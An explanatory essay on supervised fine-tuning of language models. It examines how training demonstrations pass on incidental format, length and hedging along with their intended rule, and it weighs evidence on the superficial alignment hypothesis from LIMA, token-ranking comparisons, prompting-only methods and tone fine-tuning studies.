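# How fine-tuning examples pass on style, length and hedging along with the rule they were written to show

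## What a training example shows besides its rule

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which is fluent and contains a lot of information but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, a base model may answer it or might continue with more questions, as a page of exam problems would.

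Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) defines it as further optimising a pretrained model on curated input–output pairs, often before reinforcement learning. Each pair is a demonstration, made up of a prompt and a response that the model learns to reproduce. Developers commonly use demonstrations to teach a model a rule. For example, a developer who wants a model to ask for missing details before it books a flight can write a few hundred responses that do so and train on them. But each response also has a length, a layout, a tone and some degree of caution, and the model is trained on those too. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes datasets that carry such incidental patterns alongside the intended ones, often without their developers noticing.

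### The loss function

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response, and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. The SFT loss for one demonstration is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the response tokens before position $t$. For each token, take the probability that the model gives it in that position, take the logarithm, flip the sign, and add up. Training changes $\theta$ so as to make the total over all demonstrations smaller.

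Prompt tokens usually don't contribute to the update in fine-tuning. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to mask the system and user tokens. Every token in the response contributes, including the special marker that ends the assistant's turn.

The formula doesn't mark which tokens carry the rule. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) gives a more general version in which a weight $w_t$ multiplies each term, and standard SFT is the case where every weight equals 1. A developer could set higher weights on the tokens that carry the rule, but would have to specify those tokens separately, because the demonstration doesn't identify them.

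### Intended and incidental features

The intended rule is the behaviour that a demonstration's writers meant it to teach, stated as a condition and what to do when it holds. An incidental feature is any regular property of the demonstrations that their writers did not mean to teach. Format is the visible layout of a response, including lists, headings, boxed answers and fixed openings. Register is its tone and level of formality, and length is its number of tokens. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "perhaps" or "it may be".

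Whether a feature of a training example is incidental depends on what the developers meant to teach. In the heart-medicine project just mentioned, the base model did not reliably produce the tags that the later reinforcement learning needed, so the developers used SFT to teach them, and the format was the intended rule. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also used a deliberate style. Its hand-written answers have a uniform tone, and many open by acknowledging the question. Answers from one web source were discarded if they were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters. The paper also proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that alignment training mostly teaches a model which formats to use with users. Uniformity becomes a problem when it is accidental, or when the developers wanted it for only some prompts.

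The intended and incidental parts of a training example do not always correspond to content and style. A rough test for telling content from style is to delete or swap a feature and ask whether a reader who acted on the response would then do anything differently. For example, an answer might recommend ibuprofen for a sore knee "unless you have kidney disease". Some readers will not take ibuprofen because of that caveat, so it is content. "Every body is different" also reads as a caveat, but it changes nobody's behaviour, so it is style.

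"Probably" is harder to classify. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) shows that one word can belong either to the content of an assertion, which is the proposition put forward, or to its force, which is how the speaker commits to that proposition. As a reply to "Who left the party?", the sentence "Jane probably left the party" is hedged, because it puts forward that Jane left with less than full commitment. As a reply to "Who probably left the party?", the same sentence is a plain claim about a probability. In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk tests for the difference by putting "I don't know, but" in front of the reply, which sounds natural in the hedged case and contradictory in the other. A search for hedging words will therefore miscount hedges. It would include the "probably" in a reply to a patient who asks how likely a treatment is to work, where the word is part of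 the information the patient asked for.

Layout can carry information as well. In instructions for replacing a tap, numbered steps show that the water must be shut off before anything is unscrewed. Bullets would lose that order unless the wording made it clear. Numbering five things to pack for a weekend adds no information. Length can also affect content. Suppose a one-sentence answer about removing mould from a bathroom wall correctly recommends diluted bleach but leaves out the warning against mixing bleach with ammonia. A developer who trains a model on a few hundred answers that short, meaning only to teach brevity, also trains it to omit warnings.

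Incidental features can be matters of content as well as style. If every example in a set happened to advise against spending money, thrift would be an incidental feature of that set, and checking the layout of the examples would not reveal it.

### An invented example: 200 pieces of advice

Suppose a developer wants to teach a model to name the strongest consideration against any advice it gives. To demonstrate this rule, the developer writes 200 answers to people asking for advice. Each answer runs to about 300 tokens, uses bullets, opens by praising the question and closes with a hedge. The figures below are also hypothetical.

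In one of the 200 a user asks whether to pay off a student loan early out of savings. The response begins "What a thoughtful question", recommends doing it, gives reasons in bullets, states that the strongest reason against is that it would leave the user with no cash after losing a job, and ends "Of course, this may not be right for everyone." A rough count gives:

| Part of the response | Tokens | What it mainly carries |
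|---|---|---|
| Opening praise | 15 | register |
| Bullets, bold type, line breaks | 24 | format |
| The advice and the reasons for it | 200 | subject matter, in a certain register |
| The strongest consideration against | 35 | the intended rule |
| Closing hedge | 25 | caution |
| End-of-turn marker | 1 | length |

Of the 300 tokens in the response, 35 (about 12 per cent) show the rule. Another 65 (about 22 per cent) clearly show manner, and the remaining two thirds are advice that the model could have given without learning the rule. Even 35 is an overcount, because once the response has reached "leave you with no", a word or two determines which objection it raises, and the other words only complete the sentence grammatically.

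The objection and the closing hedge are close together and both sound cautious, but the objection states a specific drawback without qualification, while the hedge only weakens the commitment to everything before it. A model could learn a general habit of ending advice on a doubtful note, and a quick reader might mistake that habit for the rule.

Token counts are only part of the story, since tokens do not contribute equally to the sum. With natural logarithms, and invented probabilities for the model before fine-tuning:

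| Token | Probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "What", first word of the praise | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| "question", after "What a thoughtful" | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| "cash", after "leave you with no" | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| "job", after "losing a" | 0.90 | 0.11 |

One unlikely word of flattery accounts for two thirds of the total for these four tokens. The corrections are also largest for unlikely tokens. Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score for the demonstrated token is that token's probability minus 1. This is −0.99 for "What" and −0.10 for "job", so the push towards "What" is about ten times as strong. They point out that a low probability can mean either that the model lacks something the demonstration supplies, or that it already favours a good alternative and the demonstration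 is merely phrased differently. SFT corrects the model equally strongly in both cases, even though a model that would have opened with "Yes, if you have an emergency fund" was making no mistake.

Repetition also matters. All 200 responses open with "What", so each example in a pass through the data raises that word's probability in nearly the same position. Only a handful contain "Cash". The opening should become near-certain early in training and then add almost nothing to the loss, while the choice of objection should stay hard to predict because it differs every time.

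Heimann and Jacob (2026) measured something close to this imbalance in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*. They fine-tuned models on questions of housing law, where citation strings took up 81 per cent of the loss weight and the answers being taught only 5 per cent. Standard supervised fine-tuning raised one 9-billion-parameter model's recall of the citations from 0.58 to 0.99, but raised its answer score only from 0.56 to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers labelled the tokens by role and gave each role an equal share of the loss, the answer score reached 0.76 and citation recall was 0.98. They were teaching facts, and a behavioural rule may respond differently. Still, both runs used the same model and documents, and changing only how the loss weighted the tokens changed how much of the intended material the model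 learned.

### Why the examples cannot settle what the model learns

Now suppose training succeeds completely and the model reproduces all 200 responses. What will it do with a new prompt? At least four policies fit the demonstrations equally well, provided that the strongest objection in each of the 200 was also the one people usually raise on that topic:

| Policy | On a factual question | On advice with an unusual strongest objection |
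|---|---|---|
| Name the strongest objection to any advice; use the trained manner for advice only | Ordinary answer | Names it |
| Name the strongest objection to any advice; use the trained manner for everything | Praise, bullets, 300 tokens, a closing hedge | Names it |
| Name the usual objection for the topic; use the trained manner for advice only | Ordinary answer | Names a familiar objection and misses the strongest |
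| Object to whatever comes up; use the trained manner for advice only | Answers, then argues against the answer | Names it |

The table leaves out a fifth policy, most likely the one the developer wants, which is to follow the rule and fit the manner to the occasion. It is left out because it fits the data worse. A model with this policy gives some probability to answering the loan question in two plain sentences, so it gives less to the 300-token bulleted version, and its loss on that demonstration is higher. Loss on the training prompts is lowest for a model that gives the demonstrated manner a probability of 1.

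Reproducing the responses requires both the rule and the manner, so the model isn't learning manner as a shortcut in place of the rule. The data don't settle how far each extends, or whether the model has learned the rule itself or another pattern that happened to agree with it 200 times. Murray and colleagues similarly note that post-training data show that a behaviour should occur but rarely show all the conditions under which it should. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) restates the old, general argument that deductive logic forces no relation between seen and unseen data, so anything that learns must bring its own assumptions, called its inductive bias.

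For a fine-tuned model, much of that bias comes from earlier training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of one base model on different sets of documents, then fine-tuned both on identical chats expressing preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents explained such preferences by affordability, the other by attachment to America. After fine-tuning, the first model favoured cheaper art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar effect exactly for a very simple kind of network. Many solutions fit the fine-tuning data, and what the network learned in pretraining can change which of them it reaches.

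The bias does not always favour shallow features. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports fine-tuning runs on tasks where a surface property of a sentence and a grammatical one predicted the label equally well. RoBERTa, an earlier language model, began to favour the grammatical property only after more than a billion words of pretraining, although it could represent both kinds with far less. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) put the examples in the prompt instead of training on them, and found that GPT-3 models leaned strongly towards sentiment over punctuation. These results are mildly encouraging for the rule about objections, which depends on meaning. They give no reason to expect a model to ignore the praise and the bullets, because no other feature competes with those.

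Ease of learning also decides. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) takes from earlier work by Lovering and colleagues the finding that two things predict a feature's influence: how easily it can be extracted from the model after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn a similar trade-off into arithmetic. Their idealised learner picks the predictor $p$ with the smallest total

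$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, $N$ the number of examples, and $D(p)$ the average number of extra bits per example that its errors cost. Say the usual-objection policy takes 50 bits to describe and loses half a bit per example, while the strongest-objection policy takes 200 bits and loses none. At 200 examples the totals are 150 and 200, and the cheaper policy wins. The two draw level at 300. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits, where colour served as the easy shortcut, and the networks switched features roughly as the sums predicted. Carrying it over to language models is a conjecture, and a model steeped in human argument may find "strongest objection" a cheap idea already.

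Under the formula, if the easier-to-learn policy makes no errors on the examples, its $D$ is zero and training favours it at every $N$. Another thousand demonstrations of the same kind would change nothing, but a few on which the policies differ might change a good deal. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with this structure. Models were trained to choose ships for trading runs on 8,192 demonstrations in which the most profitable choice was also the one a written charter required. In later cases where the charter and profit required different choices, models that had earlier read documents about charter-following dispatchers followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and models that had read about profit-seekers took the profit 92 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the demonstrations (2 per cent) with cases that favoured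 the opposite motive reduced charter-following in the first group from 90 per cent to 13 per cent, and profit-taking in the second from 92 per cent to 46 per cent.

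## The superficial alignment hypothesis and the evidence for it

A model should need few demonstrations to pick up their manner, because it repeats from one response to the next and requires no new knowledge. In the 2023 LIMA paper, Zhou and colleagues went further and proposed that a model learns almost nothing else during alignment training. Their superficial alignment hypothesis states that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment training shows the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can write like a textbook, a forum quarrel or an exam paper because its training text contains all of these. On this view, alignment training selects the part of that range, or subdistribution, that reads like a helpful assistant.

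The hypothesis consists of two premises and a corollary:

- **Pretraining premise:** the model has the knowledge and skills it needs before fine-tuning starts.
- **Format premise:** what fine-tuning changes is the model's choice of format and style.
- **Few-examples corollary:** a rather small set of demonstrations is therefore enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

The corollary follows from the premises, but it could be true even if they were false. Showing that a few examples suffice is weak evidence about what those examples taught, because a small amount of data can also change something unrelated to format. Replacing a few demonstrations did this in the ship-trading experiment by Baines, Bostock and colleagues.

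The hypothesis is also loosely worded. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise meaning in the original, and offers a stricter definition drawn from algorithmic information theory. It adds that supporters cite quite different facts: that few examples are needed, that few parameters need to change, or that a good prompt is enough without any training.

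### LIMA

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 demonstrations containing about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. The last column below is calculated from the average lengths they report.

| Source of the demonstrations | Examples | Average response, in tokens | Share of all response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 15% |
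| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 | 1% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |

Counted by tokens, the how-to articles probably had much more influence on training than their number suggests, and the researchers' own answers had less.

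The researchers wanted varied prompts and uniform responses. Besides limiting the length of Stack Exchange answers, they dropped any that were written in the first person or referred to other answers. They removed links and images but kept lists and code blocks. Where a wikiHow article began "This article", they changed the opening to "The following answer". These choices were about register, but they can also affect hedging, because excluding first-person answers excludes phrases like "I think" and "in my experience", which are common ways to hedge.

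Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer, or saw no significant difference, in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, then the leading model, and 58 per cent with Google's Bard. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model fine-tuned from the same LLaMA base on 52,000 examples. These results support the few-examples corollary. They also support the pretraining premise, at least for knowledge, because 1,000 examples can contain only a small part of the knowledge needed to answer 300 varied prompts. They don't test the format premise, because a preference between two answers doesn't show what training changed in the model.

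The researchers also varied the amount of training data for a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the model's answers, but more varied prompts did, as did filtering the training answers for quality and style. ChatGPT graded the model's answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale, with the top mark reserved for answers that explicitly used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. The plateau is good evidence that more data of the same kind did not raise this score. But the score partly measured layout, which a model would probably learn early, so the larger datasets may have taught other things that the score did not measure.

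LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no multi-turn conversations, and in ten test conversations 45.2 per cent of its replies were excellent. The researchers added 30 dialogues, trained again from the base model, and held ten conversations starting from the same prompts. The share of excellent replies rose to 76.1 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the model could already converse after pretraining. That is plausible, because 30 dialogues is very little data for learning such a skill from scratch. But the test doesn't show that the change was only one of format, because conversing also requires a model to keep track of what the user said several turns earlier.

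The other addition was six examples in which the user specified a document's structure, such as a product page with three named parts. An early version of LIMA could not reliably produce such documents. After the examples were added, the model could write a marketing plan for a coffee shop under the five headings a user had asked for, although the training set contained no marketing plans. The paper reports this from a few test questions and gives no score. The six examples concerned format, but they seem to have taught a conditional rule, that when the user names the parts of a document, the model should write those parts. The result supports the few-examples corollary for a rule as well as for a fixed style.

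LIMA's answers also follow the researchers' own style, including their habit of acknowledging the question first. In early experiments, this consistent format had generally improved performance. In one training example, the user is nervous about attending a first academic conference. The answer sympathises, introduces some tips, lists them as bullets and closes with reassurance. One of the published test answers, to a parent whose bright six-year-old is bored by other children, has the same four parts in the same order. It opens "That's great that your daughter is so smart!", which fits rather badly because the parent was asking for help with a problem. This single answer shows that the model could reproduce a whole structure on a new subject, but not how often it did so.

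### Comparing a tuned model with its base, token by token

The format premise needs evidence about what fine-tuning changes. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for it in the models' predictions. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the tuned model a question and let it write an answer, always taking its most probable next token.
2. At each position in that answer, give the base model the question and everything the tuned model has written so far.
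3. Rank all possible next tokens by the probability the base model gives them, and find the rank of the token that the tuned model chose.
4. Call the position unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is lower down the list.

In a comparison of Llama 2 with its chat version across 1,000 questions, 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 per cent were marginal and about 8 per cent were shifted. The shifted share was similarly low in two other pairs of models, whose tuned versions had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. The shifted tokens were mostly words that set a tone or organise an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or words that belong to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. The differences shrank as an answer went on.

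This directly supports the format premise, and the unshifted facts support the pretraining premise. Lin and colleagues did not test the few-examples corollary, because they compared finished chat models and did not vary the amount of training data. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated the ranking on newer models and found a similar pattern, with 78.9 per cent of positions unshifted and 5.5 per cent shifted after supervised fine-tuning. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still cites the hypothesis, together with the finding that changes concentrate in early and stylistic tokens.

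In the second step, however, the base model only continues an answer that the tuned model has already begun in its own style. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question whose answer is the Chihuahua. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model answers fluently. Without such an opening, it might not answer at all. A high rate of agreement therefore means that the two models would usually continue the same text in the same way. They could still write very different answers if each started from the question alone.

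A few changed tokens can also matter a great deal. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95 per cent of moves, but working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could still be very hard.

An experiment on mathematical reasoning supports this. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a base model with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct final answers. The base model solved about 8 per cent of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and one of the trained versions solved about 25 per cent. The team then generated solutions with the base model, but took the next token from this trained version wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. Changing about 38 tokens per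 solution, or just under 4 per cent, raised the base model's accuracy to that of the trained version. For a stronger version, which solved about 44 per cent of the problems, the same procedure required changing about 8 per cent of tokens.

At the positions where the models differed strongly, over 80 per cent of the trained model's top choices were already among the base model's top three, so Lin and colleagues' scale would count most of these changes as unshifted or marginal. This supports the pretraining premise, because the better choice was usually one the base model already ranked highly. But a change from second place to first can decide whether a solution is correct, which weakens the inference from "few tokens changed" to "only the style changed".

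Supervised fine-tuning seems to change a model's output more than reinforcement learning does. *Sparse but Critical* reports larger differences after supervised fine-tuning, spread over the whole response but still higher near the start. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found many shifted positions throughout the answers of models fine-tuned on worked mathematics, and far fewer after reinforcement learning. Whether the changes concentrate in the opening words may therefore depend on the training data. A base model mostly learns to begin differently from ordinary chat demonstrations, but long worked solutions train it to change how it reasons at every step.

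Lin and colleagues also tried to make a base model act as an assistant without fine-tuning it. Their method, URIAL, places a general description of a good assistant and three sample exchanges before the user's question. The sample answers reword the question in an engaging way, list points where that suits the question, and end with a short summary. OpenAI models rated the answers out of 5 on six qualities. The base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while its official fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. On the weaker Llama 2 7B, URIAL scored 4.33 and the chat version 4.47. Sample answers in a plain style, without the description of a good assistant, scored only 3.18.

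No parameters changed, so the model could already do everything it did in these answers. This is some of the best evidence for the pretraining premise, within the tasks tested. Lin and colleagues note that the prompted models remained weak at coding and mathematics. The gap between 3.18 and 4.33 supports the format premise by showing that presentation mattered a lot. But the better prompt also included instructions on how to behave and an example of declining a harmful request, so we can't attribute the whole gap to style. Even if a prompt and a fine-tuning run earn equal scores, they may have changed different things.

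### Isolating the superficial part

Token comparisons show where two models differ, but not how much of the difference is superficial. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that share by restricting which part of the base model could change.

A language model first turns the text so far, $x_t$, into a list of numbers $f(x_t)$ that summarises it. Most of the model's layers do this work. A final layer, the matrix $W$, then turns those numbers into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues kept the base model's $f_b$ fixed and added an adjustable correction to its final layer only:

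$$\text{scores}_t = (W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x_t)$$

They trained $\Delta W$ to make the resulting probabilities match those of the aligned model, the company's finished chat version, as closely as possible. They call what this correction can capture "superficial knowledge" because it changes which token the model picks without changing how the model processes the text. The table gives the share of the aligned model's improvement that the correction recovered, calculated from their scores.

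| Base model | School mathematics | Truthful and informative answers | Avoiding harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62% | 67% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen 3B | 38% | 74% | 100% |

The base and aligned Llama models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of a response, where the correction removed nearly all of the differences. It was less effective later in the response. It mostly changed tokens that structure an answer. For instance, it replaced heading marks with "To", which began the phrase "To find the total cost", and it replaced "The" with "Therefore" before a conclusion.

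One of their examples shows the limit of the correction, which improves the layout and gets the model through most of a problem but doesn't prevent an error in addition. A customer buys three kinds of pastry, costing $204, $160 and $330. The base model adds up the prices per dozen and ignores the quantities. With the correction, it works in steps and gets all three amounts right, but then gives the total as $894. The aligned model gives the correct total, $694.

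These results support the format premise for refusals and for the openings of answers, and count against a strict version of it for mathematics. How far they do either depends on the definition of "superficial", which here means "recoverable by changing the last layer", not "stylistic". The numbers that reach the last layer already hold a great deal of information about the text, so a correction based on them can favour a fact or a refusal as easily as a heading. Chen and colleagues also trained the correction on questions from the same four test collections that they used for evaluation, though on different questions, so some of the gain may be specific to those tests. The experiment mostly doesn't test the few-examples corollary, but for comparison they also fine-tuned the Llama 2 base models on LIMA's data. The share of harmful answers rose from 66 to 84 per cent on the 7B model and from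 80 to 82 per cent on the 13B. A set of 1,000 examples can teach only what the examples demonstrate, and only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 involve malicious or toxic requests.

### Following instructions without training on instructions

If a model already learns in pretraining which responses suit which requests, demonstrations shouldn't need to contain requests. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by replacing every prompt in LIMA's data, by then 1,030 examples, with an empty string and training two base models on the responses alone. An automatic judge then compared each model's answers with those of the same base model trained on the full pairs, with a correction for length. A score of 50 per cent would mean equal quality.

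| Training given to the base model | Wins with Llama 2 7B | Wins with OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without their prompts | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mathematics word problems only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs only | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes only | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on responses alone worked nearly as well as training on instruction-response pairs. Some responses begin by rewording the question, which could have revealed the missing instruction, but removing these openings made almost no difference. The researchers also measured how often a model gives a higher probability to the right response for an instruction than to a good response for a different instruction. The untuned Llama 2 did so 80.4 per cent of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4 per cent. The base model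 could match responses to instructions, but it gave all such responses too low a probability to produce them on its own.

This strongly supports the pretraining premise, though developers often mix instruction data into pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues therefore included OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally added any, and found much the same results.

The other rows of the table complicate the format premise. A model trained only on poems learned a format that is wrong for almost every other request, yet it answered in ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. Fine-tuning had moved it from the base model's behaviour to general question answering, which none of its demonstrations showed. The exception was the model trained on chess, which produced chess games whatever the request, perhaps because almost all games begin with one of a few moves and the model became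 nearly certain of them.

Some of the narrow format remained. In the mathematics dataset, every solution ends with four hash signs and a number. The model trained on that data used the full style, including its notation for sums, on requests that resembled the training problems. On most other requests it wrote normal answers but still ended them with the hash signs and a number. The model trained on recipes, whose examples all start with a hyphenated list of ingredients, began its answer about state names with a hyphen. An evaluator who checked only whether these models stuck to their original task would miss this formatting and wrongly conclude that the training had not spread to other requests.

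Hewitt and colleagues tested how simple the change from base model to assistant might be by writing three rules by hand and combining them with Llama 2's probabilities. The rules make ending the response steadily more likely as it gets longer, penalise any token already used, and raise or lower the probability of 15 particular words by fixed amounts. With no training, this won 24.4 per cent of comparisons, about the same as training on the best of the narrow datasets. Removing the rule about ending lowered the win rate the most, to 10.4 per cent. Ending responses at the right point seems to be a good part of what separates a base model from a passable assistant. This favours the format premise, but the rules still lost about three comparisons in four, and the experiment doesn't show what full instruction tuning adds beyond them.

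### How many examples fix a tone

Most of these experiments turn a base model into a general assistant, but developers more often want to change one thing about an existing assistant. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, measured how many demonstrations it takes to make an assistant's tone conversational. They had a language model write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, then rewrite the answers until they scored at least 75 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which rewards short sentences and short words. After fine-tuning on different amounts of this data, they counted how many answers to new questions scored 60 or more.

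| Training examples | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4% | 45.6% |
| 100 | 90.8% | 90.1% |
| 1,000 | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| 9,000 | 97.8% | 97.6% |

The untrained models scored this low even though their instructions described the tone and named the target score. Training on 100 examples produced most of the improvement, and going beyond 1,000 added little. For a single, uniform feature of register, the few-examples corollary holds with far fewer examples than LIMA used. The study doesn't test the pretraining premise, because all its models had already been through alignment training. It bears on the format premise only indirectly. The answers stayed about as close in meaning to the reference answers as before, or came slightly closer, but that measure is coarse and could miss a wrong date or a lost qualification. The reading-ease score is also coarse, since a curt answer in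 short words would count as conversational. Marquardt and Brule's sponsor, Restack, also sells tools for deploying fine-tuned models.

Their results for a small open model, Llama 3.2 1B, depended on the training settings as well as the number of examples. With 100 examples, the share of answers that passed ranged from 23 to 95 per cent. The most important setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. In one set of runs that differed only in learning rate, the lowest rate gave 23.2 per cent, hardly better than no training, and the highest gave 91.7 per cent. Five passes through 100 examples in batches of 32 allow at most about 20 updates, so at the lowest rate the parameters could change only a little. With 1,000 examples, the same low rate was enough to reach 91.1 per cent.

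## What the hypothesis gets wrong and what survives

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis mostly don't dispute results like Marquardt and Brule's, whose models learned a conversational tone from about a hundred examples. They object to how Zhou and colleagues judged LIMA a success, to the idea that fine-tuning teaches only format, and to the hypothesis's wording, which is so loose that supporters and critics often test different things.

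### Preference judgments and test scores

*MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, splits the 43 per cent of comparisons in which LIMA beat or tied with GPT-4 into 18 per cent wins and 25 per cent ties. GPT-4 won the other 57 per cent. The critique estimates that without ties LIMA would have won 29 per cent against GPT-4. The same method gives LIMA 64 per cent against Alpaca, the model trained on 52,000 examples. Counting ties therefore made LIMA look better against GPT-4, but LIMA still comes out ahead of Alpaca without them, and that comparison bears most on the number of examples.

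The critique's main complaint is that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks, so readers can't tell whether the preferred answers were correct. One commenter replied that several of the benchmarks the critic wanted, such as the knowledge test MMLU, measure capabilities that alignment training is unlikely to improve. Another thought human evaluation was better than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and some are badly designed. Both are fair defences of the evaluation, but the first is also a reason to run the tests, since the hypothesis predicts that capabilities will stay the same while format changes.

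Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) compared the two kinds of measurement in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task, either GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or SubQA, whose questions take two factual steps to answer. They scored the models' answers for accuracy and had GPT-4o choose between them using the grading prompt from the LIMA paper.

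| Test | Accuracy after LIMA's examples | Accuracy after task examples | Judge preferred the LIMA-tuned model | Judge preferred the task-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step factual questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the LIMA-tuned model was right 14.7 per cent of the time but won 84.4 per cent of the comparisons, so it won with a wrong answer in at least roughly 70 per cent of them. The judge was probably responding to style. A model trained on the mathematics examples writes a bare chain of sub-questions and sums, which makes a chatty answer look more helpful by comparison. Judges' preference for long answers may also have contributed. On the factual questions, the judge favoured the more accurate model. Preference scores are therefore not always misleading, but it is impossible to tell from the score alone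 when they are.

Format may also explain some of the gap in accuracy. A scoring program that looks for GSM8K's four hash signs before the final number would mark a correct answer wrong if it were laid out differently. A supporter of the hypothesis could go further and argue that LIMA's examples, mostly advice and explanation, taught the wrong format for mathematics, and that the task examples taught the right one. Testing that argument requires finding out which errors disappear as examples are added.

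### Which errors disappear with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of four kinds of task. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is accuracy in per cent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each model and dataset. The larger $b$ is, the less each extra example helps. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, $a$ is 19.5 and $b$ is 7.7, which gives accuracies of about 36 per cent at 100 examples, 48 per cent at 1,000 and 62 per cent at 7,500. The last column below gives the relative improvement from multiplying the number of examples by ten, calculated from the fitted values for the same model.

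| Training data | $b$ | Gain from ten times as many examples |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7.7 | 35% |
| Two-step factual questions | 7.8 | 34% |
| Instruction following, detailed prompts | 11.9 | 21% |
| Instruction following, simple prompts | 21.1 | 12% |
| Coding | 23.4 | 10% |

Each curve is fitted to at most about five dataset sizes, so another slowly rising curve might fit as well. The fitted trend can't continue indefinitely, because the mathematics curve would pass 100 per cent at around 280,000 examples. Within the tested range, coding improved so slowly after the first hundred examples that the few-examples corollary is nearly right for it. The corollary is clearly wrong for mathematics, if "enough" means that more examples of the same kind would add little.

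To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes:

1. They took a base model and versions of it trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set, and ran each on the test questions.
2. They kept only the wrong answers.
3. They asked GPT-4o, in separate prompts, whether each wrong answer departed from the layout the examples taught, whether its reasoning was faulty and, for mathematics, whether it contained an arithmetic slip. One answer could have all three faults.

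Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set.

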